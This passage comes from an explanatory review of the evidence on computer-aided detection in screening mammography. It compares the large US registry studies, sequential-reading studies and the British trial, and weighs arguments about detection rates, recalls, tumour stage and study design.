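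CAD probably did not cause the fall in cancer detection at the facilities that adopted it. Yee reported that radiologists there found 3.6 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before CAD and 3.2 after, and that the whole fall was in invasive cancers, which went from 2.8 to 2.3. The fall disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the year of the mammogram and for changes in the women screened, such as how many were taking hormone therapy. The adjusted odds ratio for finding a cancer was 1.01.

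The same caution applies to the first study, whose main model adjusted for many things but not for the calendar year. If radiologists across the country were recalling more women each year, the model would have attributed some of that rise to CAD, because the CAD mammograms came last. Allowing for the year may partly explain why the second estimate of the harm was so much smaller.

The team found no sign that invasive cancers were smaller or at an earlier stage after CAD was introduced, as they should have been if CAD brought forward their diagnosis. Before CAD, 60% of the invasive cancers were at stage 1, the earliest, and afterwards 58% were. The average tumour measured 18.6 millimetres before and 19.4 after. The adjusted odds ratios for stage and for size were 0.97 and 0.92, neither statistically significant. The share of women whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes hardly changed,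 from 73% to 74%.

The odds ratio for sensitivity with CAD was 1.06 overall, 0.96 for invasive cancer and 1.55 for DCIS. Neither the overall figure nor the DCIS figure was statistically significant. Any gain in sensitivity from CAD seems to have come mostly from DCIS. This fits the software's strength in detecting calcifications, which are a common sign of DCIS.

The team acknowledged that scanning film for the software can add noise that affects the marks, and that they had assumed a facility with CAD used it on every mammogram. Where that assumption was wrong, the study counted some readings done without CAD as CAD readings, which would normally hide part of any difference between the two groups, whether CAD helped or harmed.

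One co-author was a medical consultant for Hologic, which sold ImageChecker by then, and held stock options in the company. Hologic had no part in the research, but these ties make it hard to argue that the team had an interest in seeing CAD fail.

### Older women on Medicare

Fenton's team used a new source of data for its third study, *Short-Term Outcomes of Screening Mammography Using Computer-Aided Detection* (2013), which covers 409,459 mammograms taken from 2001 to 2006 of 163,099 women on Medicare aged 67 to 89. CAD was spreading quickly in those years, so the team could compare many women who had it with many who didn't. They identified the use of CAD from billing codes, then looked at which cancers and further tests the women went on to have.

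Science Codex's *Computer-aided Detection Finds Invasive Breast Cancer Earlier* reports that doctors diagnosed more DCIS in women screened with CAD than in those screened without it, but invasive cancer was equally common in both groups. Women without cancer had more diagnostic mammograms, ultrasound scans and biopsies if radiologists had used CAD. That agrees with the earlier studies, and it comes from records of the tests women had rather than from how radiologists coded their readings.

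Of the four studies, this one also has the result most favourable to CAD. Among women with invasive cancer, those screened with CAD were more likely to have an early-stage cancer. The total number of invasive cancers was the same in both groups, so it looks as if doctors found the same cancers sooner, which is the purpose of screening. If so, CAD had some benefit for women with invasive cancer.

However, the 2011 study, which covered more mammograms and recorded the size and stage of each tumour, found no such shift. The two samples differ in age, and the software may have helped older women more because their breasts tend to be less dense. Alternatively, the clinics that bought CAD early may have served women who had better access to care and came for screening more regularly. Those women would have had earlier-stage cancers with or without the software. This could also explain some of the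 additional tests. The published summaries do not settle the matter, so the result on stage is best treated as a real but unconfirmed point in CAD's favour.

Billing codes also record CAD use imperfectly, as the accuracy test described earlier showed, and such errors usually shrink the measured difference between two groups. The extra DCIS, the extra testing and the shift in stage may therefore all have been somewhat larger than the study found.

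### Digital mammograms

By the time Fenton's third study appeared, defenders of CAD usually argued that all the evidence was out of date. Michael Linver, a radiologist in New Mexico, accepted that the 2011 study was accurate for its period but told Yee that there was "a huge difference in the state of technology now". He found it hard to believe that the average radiologist got no benefit from current software.

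The fourth study, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015), met much of this objection by leaving out film. It covered 625,625 digital screening mammograms of 323,973 women, taken between 2003 and 2009 and drawn from five of the consortium's registries. The 271 radiologists, at 66 facilities, read 495,818 of the mammograms with CAD and 129,807 without. Of the women screened, 3,159 were diagnosed with cancer within a year of their mammogram and before the next one.

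| | With CAD | Without CAD | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% | 0.81 (0.60 to 1.10) |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% | 1.02 (0.94 to 1.11) |
| Recalls per 100 | 8.7 | 9.1 | 0.96 (0.89 to 1.04) |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.06 | 4.10 | 0.99 (0.84 to 1.15) |
| Invasive cancers found per 1,000 | 2.91 | 3.05 | 0.92 (0.77 to 1.08) |
| DCIS found per 1,000 | 1.19 | 0.95 | 1.39 (1.03 to 1.87) |
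| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 1.14 (0.87 to 1.50) |

Only the difference in DCIS is statistically significant. The confidence intervals matter more than the averages here because they limit how large CAD's benefit could have been. Lehman and colleagues wrote that, on the most optimistic view, CAD raises sensitivity by 20%, which would mean finding about one more cancer for every 1,000 women. The upper end of their interval is a 15% gain for all cancers and an 8% gain for invasive cancer. For sensitivity, the upper end is a rise from 87.3% to only about 88%. This is far less than the FDA predicted when it approved the first product, partly because these radiologists were already finding more cancers without help than the FDA had assumed. The core of the case for CAD is critics' argument that detection rates cannot measure its benefit, however large the study.

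The study still fell short of the 750,000 mammograms, half read with CAD and half without, that Fenton's team had called for. It had more than enough read with CAD but only about a third of the number needed without it, so its estimates for reading without CAD are less certain. But it was much better able than the first study to detect a benefit.

Radiologists found about a quarter more DCIS with CAD, but their sensitivity for it was no higher, at 93.2% with CAD and 94.3% without. This is probably because an overlooked DCIS seldom causes symptoms within a year, so few missed cases are counted. Finding an additional case therefore raises both the number of cancers found and the number known to exist, and the percentage hardly changes. Fenton's team pointed out in 2007 that extra cases of DCIS could be seen as cancer caught early, but also that DCIS progresses much more slowly than invasive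 cancer, so finding more of it might save few lives.

Lehman's team also checked for a learning period. They removed each radiologist's first year with CAD, compared with three months in the first study, and again found no difference on any measure. They did not publish the figures from this check.

The women in the two groups were less alike than in an ideal comparison. Lehman's team described them as similar in age, breast density and time since the last mammogram. But 73% of the mammograms read with CAD came from women whose last mammogram was about a year earlier, compared with 57.5% of those read without it. Asian and Pacific Islander women accounted for 7% of the mammograms with CAD and 34% of those without. Breast density was missing from the records for 14% of the CAD group and 40% of the other group, so it may not have been similar. The team adjusted for time since the last mammogram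 and for race, but this corrects only for measured differences.

### The radiologists who read both ways

Radiologists vary widely in skill, so if the better ones tended to work without CAD, the software would look worse than it was. Of the 271 radiologists in Lehman's study, 82 never used CAD, 82 always did, and 107 worked at some sites with it and at others without it. For those 107, Lehman's team used a statistical method that compared each radiologist's readings with CAD against their own readings without it.

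This was the worst result for CAD in any of the four studies. These radiologists' sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it (odds ratio 0.53, confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Their specificity was about the same, at 90.7% with CAD and 89.6% without.

Lehman's team found this result concerning but advised interpreting it with caution because it came from a subgroup. The small number of cancers is another reason for caution. The 107 radiologists read 337,572 mammograms with CAD and only 45,990 without. At the study's overall rate of about five cancers per 1,000, the smaller group would include some 230 women with cancer, so the difference in sensitivity amounts to about 15 of them. The upper end of the confidence interval is just below 1, and different readings of a few cancers would have removed the statistical significance.

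The readings without CAD were also not a random sample of each radiologist's work. Half of the 107 radiologists used CAD for at least 93% of their mammograms, so their readings without it came from a small and possibly unusual part of their practice, such as a second clinic with different equipment or patients. The team adjusted this comparison for the women's age, race and time since their last mammogram, but did not list breast density or the year among the adjustments. The paper also mentions that radiologists may have used CAD more often for difficult mammograms, which would make its results look worse.

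A study with many subgroups will also produce a few striking results by chance. Among women with extremely dense breasts, specificity was significantly higher with CAD (91.4% versus 89.5%). Lehman's team did not conclude from this that CAD helps women with dense breasts, and it would be inconsistent to dismiss that result while accepting the one about the 107 radiologists without question.

Radiologists also performed worse with CAD in a second analysis by Lehman's team. The team calculated the area under the accuracy curve for the 135 radiologists who had read at least one mammogram from a woman with cancer, using only the range of false-positive rates that the radiologists actually had. The area was 0.84 with CAD and 0.88 without, a significant difference. But many of these 135 must also have been among the 107, so this is not a separate confirmation.

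CAD cannot lower sensitivity if radiologists follow the second-reader protocol, so a true loss of this size would mean that many of them were not following it. Experiments on how radiologists respond to CAD marks can test that directly and are better evidence than 15 cancers in a subgroup. The figures for the 107 radiologists are a reason to take the possibility seriously, but they do not show that CAD caused missed cancers.

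### Why the extra recalls disappeared

The film-era studies and Lehman's study reached different results on false alarms. The table below gives the adjusted odds ratios from the three studies that measured sensitivity and specificity.

| | 2007 study | 2011 study | 2015 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and years | Film, 1998–2002 | Film, 1998–2006 | Digital, 2003–2009 |
| Specificity | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.02 |
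| Sensitivity, all cancers | 1.46 | 1.06 | 0.81 |
| Sensitivity, invasive cancers | 1.18 | 0.96 | 0.83 |

None of the figures for sensitivity is statistically significant, but the first two for specificity are. Fenton's team found more recalls with CAD on film mammograms. In Lehman's study, radiologists recalled 8.7 women per 100 with CAD and 9.1 without, a difference that chance could explain. People who say that CAD raised recall rates are usually relying on the film-era studies and should make that clear.

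Even in the film era, the increase was not universal. A 2004 study led by David Gur, covering 24 academic radiologists and 115,571 mammograms, found no significant change in recalls or cancer detection after a University of Pittsburgh practice introduced CAD. These specialists may have been better at dismissing false marks than radiologists in community clinics.

Improved software may explain the change. Bonnie Rush, president of a breast imaging firm in San Diego, told Yee in 2011 that newer CAD displayed fewer false marks. The manufacturers' figures support her claim, since ImageChecker 9.1 left far fewer false marks on an average normal case than the MammoReader had in 2002. Digital images also avoided the noise introduced by scanning film. Fewer false marks would have given radiologists fewer reasons to recall healthy women. This explanation is plausible but untested, because Lehman's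 data do not include the number of marks.

Radiologists may also have adapted to CAD slowly, over five or more years, which is longer than the studies could measure. A quick improvement is less likely, because CAD looked no better when Fenton's team excluded the first three months of its use or when Lehman's team excluded the first year. Slow adaptation might not be an improvement either, since a radiologist who learns to ignore all the marks will have a normal recall rate but get no benefit from the software.

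The studies' results probably also differ because they made different comparisons. Fenton's first study compared the same clinics before and after they adopted the software, at a time when recalls may have been rising for other reasons. The estimated harm was less than half as large in Fenton's second study, which adjusted for the year. Lehman's study mostly compared radiologists at different clinics, so a rise in recalls at clinics with CAD could go unnoticed if clinics without it already recalled more women.

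In Lehman's study, whether recall was higher with or without CAD depends on how the rate is calculated. Radiologists recalled 51,087 women from the 495,818 mammograms read with CAD (10.3%) and 11,701 from the 129,807 read without it (9.0%). The published rates are 8.7 per 100 with CAD and 9.1 without, but these are estimates for a radiologist in the middle of the range. The raw counts give most weight to the radiologists who read the most mammograms, and some busy radiologists who used CAD evidently recalled a lot of women.

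The best evidence on whether CAD caused the busy radiologists to recall more women comes from the 107 radiologists who read both with and without it. They cleared about the same share of healthy women either way (odds ratio 1.02, confidence interval 0.99 to 1.05). This result is much firmer than the one for their sensitivity, which depends on a handful of cancers. It suggests that the busy radiologists would have recalled many women anyway. The higher raw rate is therefore weak evidence against CAD, but it is a reason not to treat the recall rates of 8.7 and 9.1 as proof that CAD made no difference.

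CAD probably caused extra false alarms in community clinics that read film. The 2011 study's estimate of about one more per 100 women is a better guide than the 2007 study's estimate of three. In digital mammography, any increase was too small for Lehman's team to detect. The main evidence that CAD did not help is that none of the four studies found a clear gain in invasive cancer detection. The false alarms add to that evidence only for the earlier years.

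### Which objections remain

Later studies answered some criticisms of the 2007 study well. The 2011 study included 25 facilities with CAD instead of seven, and most of the mammograms in Lehman's study were read with it. Lehman's team also addressed the criticism that different radiologists had read the two groups, by comparing 107 radiologists' readings with CAD against their own readings without it. The objection that radiologists were still learning to use CAD now has little support for the first year of use.

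The objection about old software applies less to Lehman's study, because its mammograms were digital and the software of 2009 was several versions newer than that of 1998. But its data stop in 2009, six years before it appeared, and none of the four studies covers later products. Rush also complained that the 2011 study did not identify which CAD systems the clinics had used. If one product was much better than another, a study that pooled them would report only the average. The 2007 study avoids this problem because all seven clinics used ImageChecker, but it covers only the oldest versions.

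None of the later studies could rule out confounding. Clinics chose whether to buy CAD, and Lehman's 107 radiologists did not choose at random which mammograms to read with it. The direction of the resulting error is unknown, so it could have hidden either a benefit or a harm. A large hidden benefit is unlikely, however, because the studies had different weaknesses. The first relied mainly on comparing the same clinics over time, the third on billing codes, and the fourth on comparing different clinics and the same radiologists in different places. Confounding would have had to cancel a real gain in invasive cancer detection in each of these comparisons, so it is more plausible that the gain was small or absent. All of the studies could still have missed a small gain of perhaps 5%.

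Only a randomised trial of CAD against no CAD would have settled this, and the best-known randomised trial made a different comparison. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a British trial in 31,057 women that tested whether one reader with CAD could match two readers without it. A good result would show that CAD can replace a second radiologist, but American clinics rarely had a second radiologist read the mammograms.

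The four studies also can't show whether the fault lay with the software or with how people used it. The teams knew at best which mammograms radiologists had read with CAD, and in the earlier studies only which clinics had it. They did not know whether radiologists had looked at the images first, as the protocol requires. Rush said that some radiologists looked at the marks before the images, and Fenton told Yee that doctors in daily practice might not be using CAD effectively. The distinction made no difference to women screened in those years, who got the software as their clinics used it, but it matters for whether better training could have made CAD effective, a possibility Lehman's team left open.

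## The case that it helped a little and was measured wrongly

Robert Nishikawa, a medical physicist then at the University of Chicago, accepts that the largest studies found almost no rise in cancers detected with CAD, but argues that they could not have found a lasting rise even if the software worked. In his view, CAD helps radiologists find some cancers a year or so earlier, and the yearly total then falls back to its old level. He made this case in a talk at a congress in Berlin (AuntMinnie, 2011).

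Robyn Birdwell, a radiologist at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, said of CAD, "I am happy to take all the help I can get." Health Imaging's *Breast CAD Sharpens Mammo Practice* describes her 2009 article in *Radiology*, in which she judged that most of the clinical evidence favoured CAD but conceded that a "barrage" of false marks might limit the benefit.

Murray Rebner, who directed a breast centre in Michigan, told Diagnostic Imaging that most users reported finding 10% to 15% more cancers with CAD, and that his own site probably found 5% to 10% more.

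Nishikawa had a financial interest in the outcome. *Measuring the Clinical Impact of CAD on Screening Mammography*, an abstract about his mathematical model of CAD, discloses that he owned shares in R2 Technology and received research funding and royalties from it. This interest matters less for his arithmetic, which anyone can check, than for his choice of which studies to trust.

### Why detection might rise for only one year

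In Nishikawa's example, a group of women develops 100 new cancers a year. Radiologists without CAD miss 20 of them each year and find all 20 at the next year's screen. CAD cuts the misses to ten.

| | Cancers present at screening | Missed | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year before CAD | 120 (100 new, 20 left over) | 20 | 100 |
| First year with CAD | 120 (100 new, 20 left over) | 10 | 110 |
| Every later year with CAD | 110 (100 new, 10 left over) | 10 | 100 |

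In a group of women who develop 100 cancers a year, a 10% rise in detection lasts one year. Radiologists find 110 cancers that year because the extra ten come from a backlog of old misses. The backlog is then smaller, and detection returns to 100 a year because radiologists cannot keep finding more cancers than develop.

CAD still helps in the later years. Without it, radiologists in the second year would have found 80 of the new cancers and the ten left over from the first year, 90 in all. With it they find 100. Ten women a year get their diagnosis a year sooner, but a researcher who compares the years before and after CAD was introduced counts 100 cancers a year in both periods.

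Jacob Levman, a biomedical engineer at Oxford, made a related argument about sensitivity in *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* (2013). Levman imagined a centre that finds 800 cancers a year, while another 200 women learn they have cancer in the year after a negative mammogram. Its measured sensitivity is 800 ÷ 1,000, or 80%. If CAD then finds 100 more cancers that radiologists would otherwise have found at the next screen, measured sensitivity rises only to 900 ÷ 1,100, or 81.8%.

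The true gain in his example is much larger. Radiologists were already missing those 100 cancers before CAD, but nobody counted them as misses because they weren't diagnosed within the year. Counting them gives a sensitivity before CAD of 800 ÷ 1,100, or 72.7%, so CAD added nine points. If the example runs for another year, the backlog is gone and the centre finds 800 cancers again. Measured sensitivity then goes back to 80%, and the figures no longer show any gain.

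Levman applied this to the two studies by Fenton's team that measured sensitivity, and concluded that CAD was helping. That goes too far, because his example shows only that a researcher could overlook a real gain, not that there was one. He also suggested that the effect might explain why Fenton's team found in 2011 that sensitivity was higher at clinics without CAD. In his example, however, the effect can erase a gain but cannot turn it into a loss. The effect also has no bearing on false alarms, so the finding of extra recalls in the film era stands whether or not CAD improved detection.

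### What the argument assumes

The example assumes that every missed cancer stays undetected until the next screen, but some women find a lump first. If CAD catches one of those cancers, it turns an interval cancer into a screen-detected one, which is a lasting gain in the number found at screening. If a share *p* of missed cancers come to light between screens, radiologists eventually find 100 − 20*p* cancers a year at screening without CAD and 100 − 10*p* with it.

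| Share of missed cancers that appear between screens | Found each year without CAD | Found each year with CAD | Lasting rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| A quarter | 95 | 97.5 | 2.6% |
| Half | 90 | 95 | 5.6% |
| All | 80 | 90 | 12.5% |

The real share of misses that a radiologist might have caught is probably low. Nishikawa estimated that radiologists miss fewer than one detectable cancer per 1,000 women. Lehman's team counted about 0.7 interval cancers per 1,000. In Florence, according to *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, about 12% of interval cancers had been clearly visible at the earlier screen, 26% had shown only minimal signs and 62% had shown nothing. Applying those proportions to Lehman's American rate gives between 0.1 and 0.3 interval cancers per 1,000 that a radiologist might have caught, or roughly 10% to 30% of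 the misses. The lasting rise would then be between 1% and 3%, too small for any of the large studies to distinguish from zero.

Nishikawa also assumes that every cancer would eventually be found, which is doubtful for DCIS because some cases would never have caused symptoms. If radiologists using CAD find some of these cases that would otherwise never have been found, the detection rate rises permanently. Lehman's team found a lasting rise in DCIS. Levman interprets the extra DCIS as cancer caught before it becomes invasive, and points out that in Fenton's first study invasive detection fell by 12% as DCIS detection rose by 34%. Neither change was statistically significant, and most DCIS would take longer than the study's 18 months of CAD use to become invasive. Finding harmless DCIS and preventing invasive cancer would both raise the DCIS count at first, and only long follow-up can distinguish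 them.

The return to the old level also takes time. A "year" in the example is one round of screening, the time before the same women come back. At the seven clinics in Fenton's first study, most women returned within 9 to 20 months, and the clinics used CAD for 18 months on average. So more than half of the CAD mammograms probably came from women's first round with the software, when Nishikawa expects a clear rise. A 10% rise over two-thirds of the period would average about 7% overall, but the actual rise was 1%.

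That does not refute him, since only 156 women in the CAD group had cancer and chance could easily hide a 7% rise. But the small numbers explain the result well enough without his argument. His argument suits Fenton's second study better, where clinics had used CAD for 28 months on average and the expected rise would have been nearer 4%. According to NEJM Clinician, 1,013 women in that study's CAD group had cancer, so chance alone could move the detection rate by about 7% in either direction.

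### Size, stage and interval cancers

If CAD brings diagnoses forward, tumours should be smaller and at an earlier stage when they are found. Nishikawa calls size and stage the right measures, and Fenton's team agrees that they matter, writing in 2011 that any effect on deaths "may depend on earlier detection of invasive breast cancer" (quoted in MDedge). Much of the dispute over outcome measures is therefore about the detection rate and sensitivity, and the two sides could use data on tumour size and stage to settle whether CAD leads to earlier diagnosis.

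The data on tumour size and stage do not favour CAD, but they are a weaker test than they appear. Only ten of the 100 cancers in Nishikawa's example are found early. If radiologists find those ten a year sooner, when they measure 12 millimetres instead of 20, the average over all 100 falls by 0.8 millimetres. Fenton's team found in 2011 that the average rose by 0.8 millimetres after clinics installed CAD, and that the share of invasive cancers at stage 1 fell by two percentage points. Both changes are the opposite of what Nishikawa predicts, but neither was statistically significant after adjustment, and a shift of the size he predicts would have been hard to detect among about 1,000 women with cancer.

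The study of older women on Medicare, by contrast, had a favourable result. Fierce Healthcare's *Mammo plus CAD increases cancer detection at cost of more false positives* reports that the study found more non-invasive and more early-stage invasive cancer with CAD. The total number of invasive cancers hardly changed. Nishikawa had predicted both findings. This leaves one favourable result and one unfavourable one, and the favourable one may reflect which women went to clinics with CAD.

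The third possible measure is the rate of interval cancers, which should fall if CAD catches cancers that women would otherwise have noticed themselves. Lehman's team found no such fall.

The Florence researchers estimated how large a fall to expect. They asked 19 radiologists to read 120 old mammograms, all originally reported as negative. Thirty-one belonged to women who developed an interval cancer within two years. The radiologists read the set unaided, then again one or two weeks later with the software's marks printed on paper. The share of cancer readings that led to a recall rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, and the share of healthy women recalled from 16.9% to 23.9%.

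The team then estimated the effect on ordinary screening. Their programme missed about 25% of cancers. The marks had raised detection by 12.4 points for the clearly visible cancers, which made up 11.9% of the misses, and by 8.4 points for those with minimal signs, which made up 26.1%. The gain in sensitivity would therefore be 25% × (11.9% × 12.4 + 26.1% × 8.4), or about 0.9 percentage points, which means about one interval cancer in 27 would instead be caught at screening.

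The confidence interval in Lehman's study rules out a fall in interval cancers of more than about 13%, but not one of 4%. It also rules out the benefit that the early estimates implied. If radiologists had routinely acted on most of the correct marks on overlooked cancers, interval cancers should have fallen by more than the Florence estimate. The interval cancer results therefore support the view that CAD helped a little at most.

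### Recording a decision before and after the marks

Nishikawa prefers studies in which the radiologist records a decision before seeing the computer's marks and again afterwards. The same person reads the same mammogram both times, so differences between clinics, years and patients don't affect the comparison. Sequential-reading studies also avoid the steady-state problem. In the second year of his example, such a study would show 90 cancers found before the marks and 100 after them, a gain of 11%, while a study comparing detection before and after a clinic adopted the software would show no gain.

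The best-known of these studies is by Timothy Freer and Michael Ulissey, who read 12,860 screening mammograms over a year at a community breast centre in Plano, Texas, and published the results in 2001. They found 19.5% more cancers with CAD, and their recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. According to CancerNetwork, Freer told the Radiological Society of North America's annual meeting that no other new method had increased his centre's detection rate by 20% at one time. The 19.5% increase is an imprecise estimate, because it represents eight extra cancers on top of 41. Freer and Ulissey recalled about 150 more women with CAD, roughly one in 19 of whom had cancer.

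Two later studies found smaller gains. Birdwell and her colleagues at Stanford reported 7.4% more cancers among 8,682 women, which would be two or three extra cancers at the usual cancer rate. Morton, Whaley and colleagues (2006), in *Screening mammograms*, reported eight cancers beyond the 105 that radiologists found alone, a gain of 7.6%, in 21,349 mammograms. The software had marked 86 of those 113 cancers. The team said that radiologists alone had found 92.9% of the cancers, but that is a share of the 113 and leaves out any that both the radiologist and the software missed.

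Nishikawa pooled seven large sequential studies. Cancers found rose by 9.3% (range 6.3% to 12.9%) and recalls by 12.4% (range 9.5% to 17.1%). The positive predictive value barely changed, from 5.0% to 4.9%. AuntMinnie reports a comparison of 11 large studies of both designs, in which the pooled rise in detection for the sequential studies was 5.3%. The estimate may therefore depend a good deal on which studies are included and how they are weighted.

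His model shows why he regards nearly equal percentage rises in detected cancers and recalls as good news. A radiologist who simply becomes less strict recalls more women whose mammograms look less suspicious than those already recalled. A smaller share of these added women have cancer, so detected cancers rise by much less than recalls. If detected cancers rise almost as fast as recalls, the radiologist is telling healthy and diseased breasts apart more accurately.

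At a positive predictive value of 5%, 50 of every 1,000 recalled women have cancer. On the pooled figures, CAD adds 124 recalls and about 4.7 cancers, so one in 27 of the added women has cancer, compared with one in 20 before. An earlier estimate by Karla Kerlikowske, a critic of CAD, works out at about one in 25. Supporters and critics nearly agree on what CAD does when researchers measure it on the same mammograms. They disagree over whether the extra cancers found justify the false alarms, and whether the gain persists outside a study. On the first question, Nishikawa assigned values to correct and mistaken decisions, applied them to data from a large trial of digital mammography, and concluded that CAD was beneficial. Someone who gave more weight to the harm of false alarms could reach the opposite conclusion.

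### How the unaided reading can mislead

A sequential study depends on the unaided reading being the same as the one the radiologist would have given without CAD. Nishikawa described two ways it might differ.

A radiologist who knows that the software will mark the images may hurry the first reading. One radiologist described taking a cursory first look, then viewing the marks, then doing the real reading. The unaided score is then too low, and the software gets credit for cancers that the radiologist would have found alone with ordinary care. If four of the eight extra cancers in the 2006 study were of this kind, the true gain was four cancers on top of the 109 that radiologists would have found unaided, or 3.7%, about half the published figure.

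A radiologist who takes part in a study may also read with unusual care, to avoid being outperformed by the software in front of colleagues. This inflates the unaided score and leaves fewer cancers for CAD to find, so the study understates the benefit. Nishikawa said that nobody can tell from the published papers which of the two happened, or whether both did.

Nishikawa admired a method that Gilbert's team used in a British study. They left out the CAD marks in a small share of cases, so the radiologists knew that for any mammogram they might get no marks to prompt a second look. This should stop them from rushing, but it may also make them more careful than usual, which would lead the study to underestimate CAD's benefit. Nishikawa preferred a slight underestimate to an overestimate.

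The usual design has another problem, which he did not raise, at least in the talk. Like the Florence calculation, it assumes that radiologists follow the second-reader protocol and drop nothing. The count of cancers therefore cannot fall, so a range of 6.3% to 12.9% is little evidence that CAD is useful, even though it excludes zero. If a radiologist drops a worrying finding because the software left it unmarked, the design does not count that as a loss. Radiologists also look at each image twice, and the second look might have found some of the extra cancers without the marks. To measure what the marks contribute, a study would need a group of mammograms that radiologists reread without them.

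### The Pittsburgh practice

David Gur's Pittsburgh study is the usual counter-example to Freer and Ulissey. His team compared 56,432 mammograms read without CAD to 59,139 read with it. Radiologists found 3.49 cancers per 1,000 without CAD and 3.55 with it. They recalled 11.39% of the women without CAD and 11.40% with it.

In an editorial for the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute*, Joann Elmore and Patricia Carney took the paper to show how hard it is to move from the test sets used for FDA approval, which contain many cancers, to screening in practice.

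The Pittsburgh study contradicts the sequential studies less than it appears to. It found a 1.7% rise in detection, with a confidence interval from −11% to 19%. That range includes Nishikawa's pooled estimate of 9.3% and almost reaches Freer and Ulissey's 19.5%. The interval is wide because each group had only about 200 detected cancers. The result is consistent with no effect, a moderate benefit or a moderate harm, so it is not proof that CAD does nothing.

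In a 2004 letter to the journal, Stephen Feig and three fellow radiologists defended CAD by separating the results of the busiest radiologists from the rest. The seven busiest of the 24, who had each read more than 8,000 screening mammograms over three years, found slightly fewer cancers with CAD (3.49 per 1,000, against 3.61 without it). The total still rose slightly, so the other 17 must have found more. Feig and his colleagues put the gain for the 17 at about a fifth, with about 14% more recalls.

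Less practised readers would plausibly gain more, since they overlook more. But the defenders picked this small subgroup after seeing the results, and Lehman's 107 radiologists, on the other side of the argument, have the same weakness. Feig's letter gives a reason to test CAD on radiologists who read fewer mammograms, but it would be wrong to treat the two subgroups differently because one favours CAD.

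### One reader with CAD against two readers

The British trial is the strongest single piece of evidence for CAD, but it compared single reading with CAD to double reading, a choice that few American clinics faced. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* describes how researchers randomly assigned 31,057 women at three English centres to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both, in the ratio 1:1:28. Because nearly all the women had both, the main comparison is between two ways of reading the same films.

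| | Two readers | One reader with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, out of 227 | 199 (87.7%) | 198 (87.2%) |
| Recall rate | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 96.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 21.1% | 18.0% |

Single reading with CAD found about as many cancers as double reading, but it led to about five more recalls per 1,000 women, a small but statistically significant increase. Both methods must have found at least 170 of the same cancers, so each found at most about 29 that the other missed. The tumours found only by single reading with CAD did not differ in pathology from those found only by double reading. With that many disagreements, the true difference in detection could be up to about six percentage points in either direction. The trial therefore shows only that the methods are roughly equal.

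The researchers concluded that CAD could also improve detection where a single reader works alone. The trial did not test this directly, because it had no group with a single reader and no software. The conclusion also depends on earlier studies, which show that two readers find more small cancers than one. If one reader with CAD does as well as two readers, then one reader with CAD must do better than one reader alone. The reasoning is sound, but each step adds uncertainty, and the trial's conditions differed greatly from American ones. British readers recalled about 4% of women, while American radiologists commonly recall around 10%. At that higher rate, radiologists have probably already picked up many of the borderline findings that CAD would mark for a British reader.

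Matthew Gromet, a radiologist in Charlotte, North Carolina, made a similar comparison under American conditions. His group read every screening mammogram twice until 2003, then switched to one reader with CAD. *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* (Yee, 2008) presented the results for 231,221 mammograms read by the same nine radiologists.

| | Recall rate | Sensitivity | Cancers found per 1,000 |
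|---|---|---|---|
| First radiologist alone, during double reading | 10.2% | 81.4% | 4.12 |
| After the second radiologist | 11.9% | 88.0% | 4.46 |
| One radiologist with CAD | 10.6% | 90.4% | 4.20 |

Gromet took this as a rebuttal of Fenton's first study. Sensitivity was nine points higher with CAD than with a single reader, for very few extra recalls, yet the number of cancers found rose by only 2%. Both results can be right only if there were fewer cancers to find in the CAD years. Dividing the detection rate by the sensitivity gives about 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the double-reading years and 4.6 in the CAD years. The difference could be due to chance, a change in follow-up or a change in which women came. It could also be that, in line with Nishikawa's argument, years of double reading had already cleared much of the backlog before CAD arrived. The comparison is good evidence that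 a practice could replace its second reader with CAD without obvious harm, but weaker evidence that CAD beats a single careful reader.

### Why the pooled reviews disagree

Paul Taylor and Henry Potts pooled the clinical studies in 2008 and found that adding CAD to a single reader produced no significant gain in cancer detection but a significant rise in recalls. Nishikawa's pooled figures show a 9.3% gain in detection. The results differ mostly because Taylor and Potts combined sequential and before-and-after studies, while Nishikawa leaves out the before-and-after studies.

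The choice matters because the before-and-after studies are the largest. Weighted by number of mammograms, the three sequential studies described above show an average gain of about 11%. Adding the Pittsburgh study, which has more than twice as many mammograms as those three combined, lowers the average to about 4%. Taylor and Potts used a more careful method, but any method gives large studies more weight. Nishikawa found the same difference between the two designs among the 11 largest studies, where the before-and-after studies showed an average gain of less than 2%.

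Meredith Noble and colleagues at ECRI, a non-profit health research institute, published another pooled review at about the same time. Noble told the Spokane Journal of Business (*Software for mammography could help find more cancer*) that with CAD "you do catch some cases that would have been missed". In the review, her team also warned of more false positives, which can lead to biopsies in healthy women. Nishikawa dismissed both reviews because they mixed the two designs.

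Sequential and before-and-after studies measure different things. A sequential study measures what the marks add to one reading, while a before-and-after study measures how much of that gain remains once the backlog of undetected cancers has shrunk. An average of the two has no clear meaning. But leaving out every before-and-after study removes the evidence from ordinary clinics and leaves only designs in which detection cannot fall. Birdwell, who defended CAD, counted studies with historical controls among those that can measure its true effect.

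The gap between the two kinds of study may also be real. According to Diagnostic Imaging, Fenton's team suggested that radiologists in practice may not follow the instructions for CAD as strictly as those working under a study protocol. If so, Nishikawa's 9% could be right for careful users and the near-zero results right for everyone else, and the steady-state argument would explain only part of the difference.

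### A trial that would decide between them

A trial to settle this would have to compare a single reader with CAD to a single reader without it on the same women, and count each reader's final decision. Gromet told Yee that randomising women to single reading without CAD would be ethically difficult. That is hard to accept, because single reading without software had been normal American practice until a few years earlier and the best evidence on CAD was in dispute.

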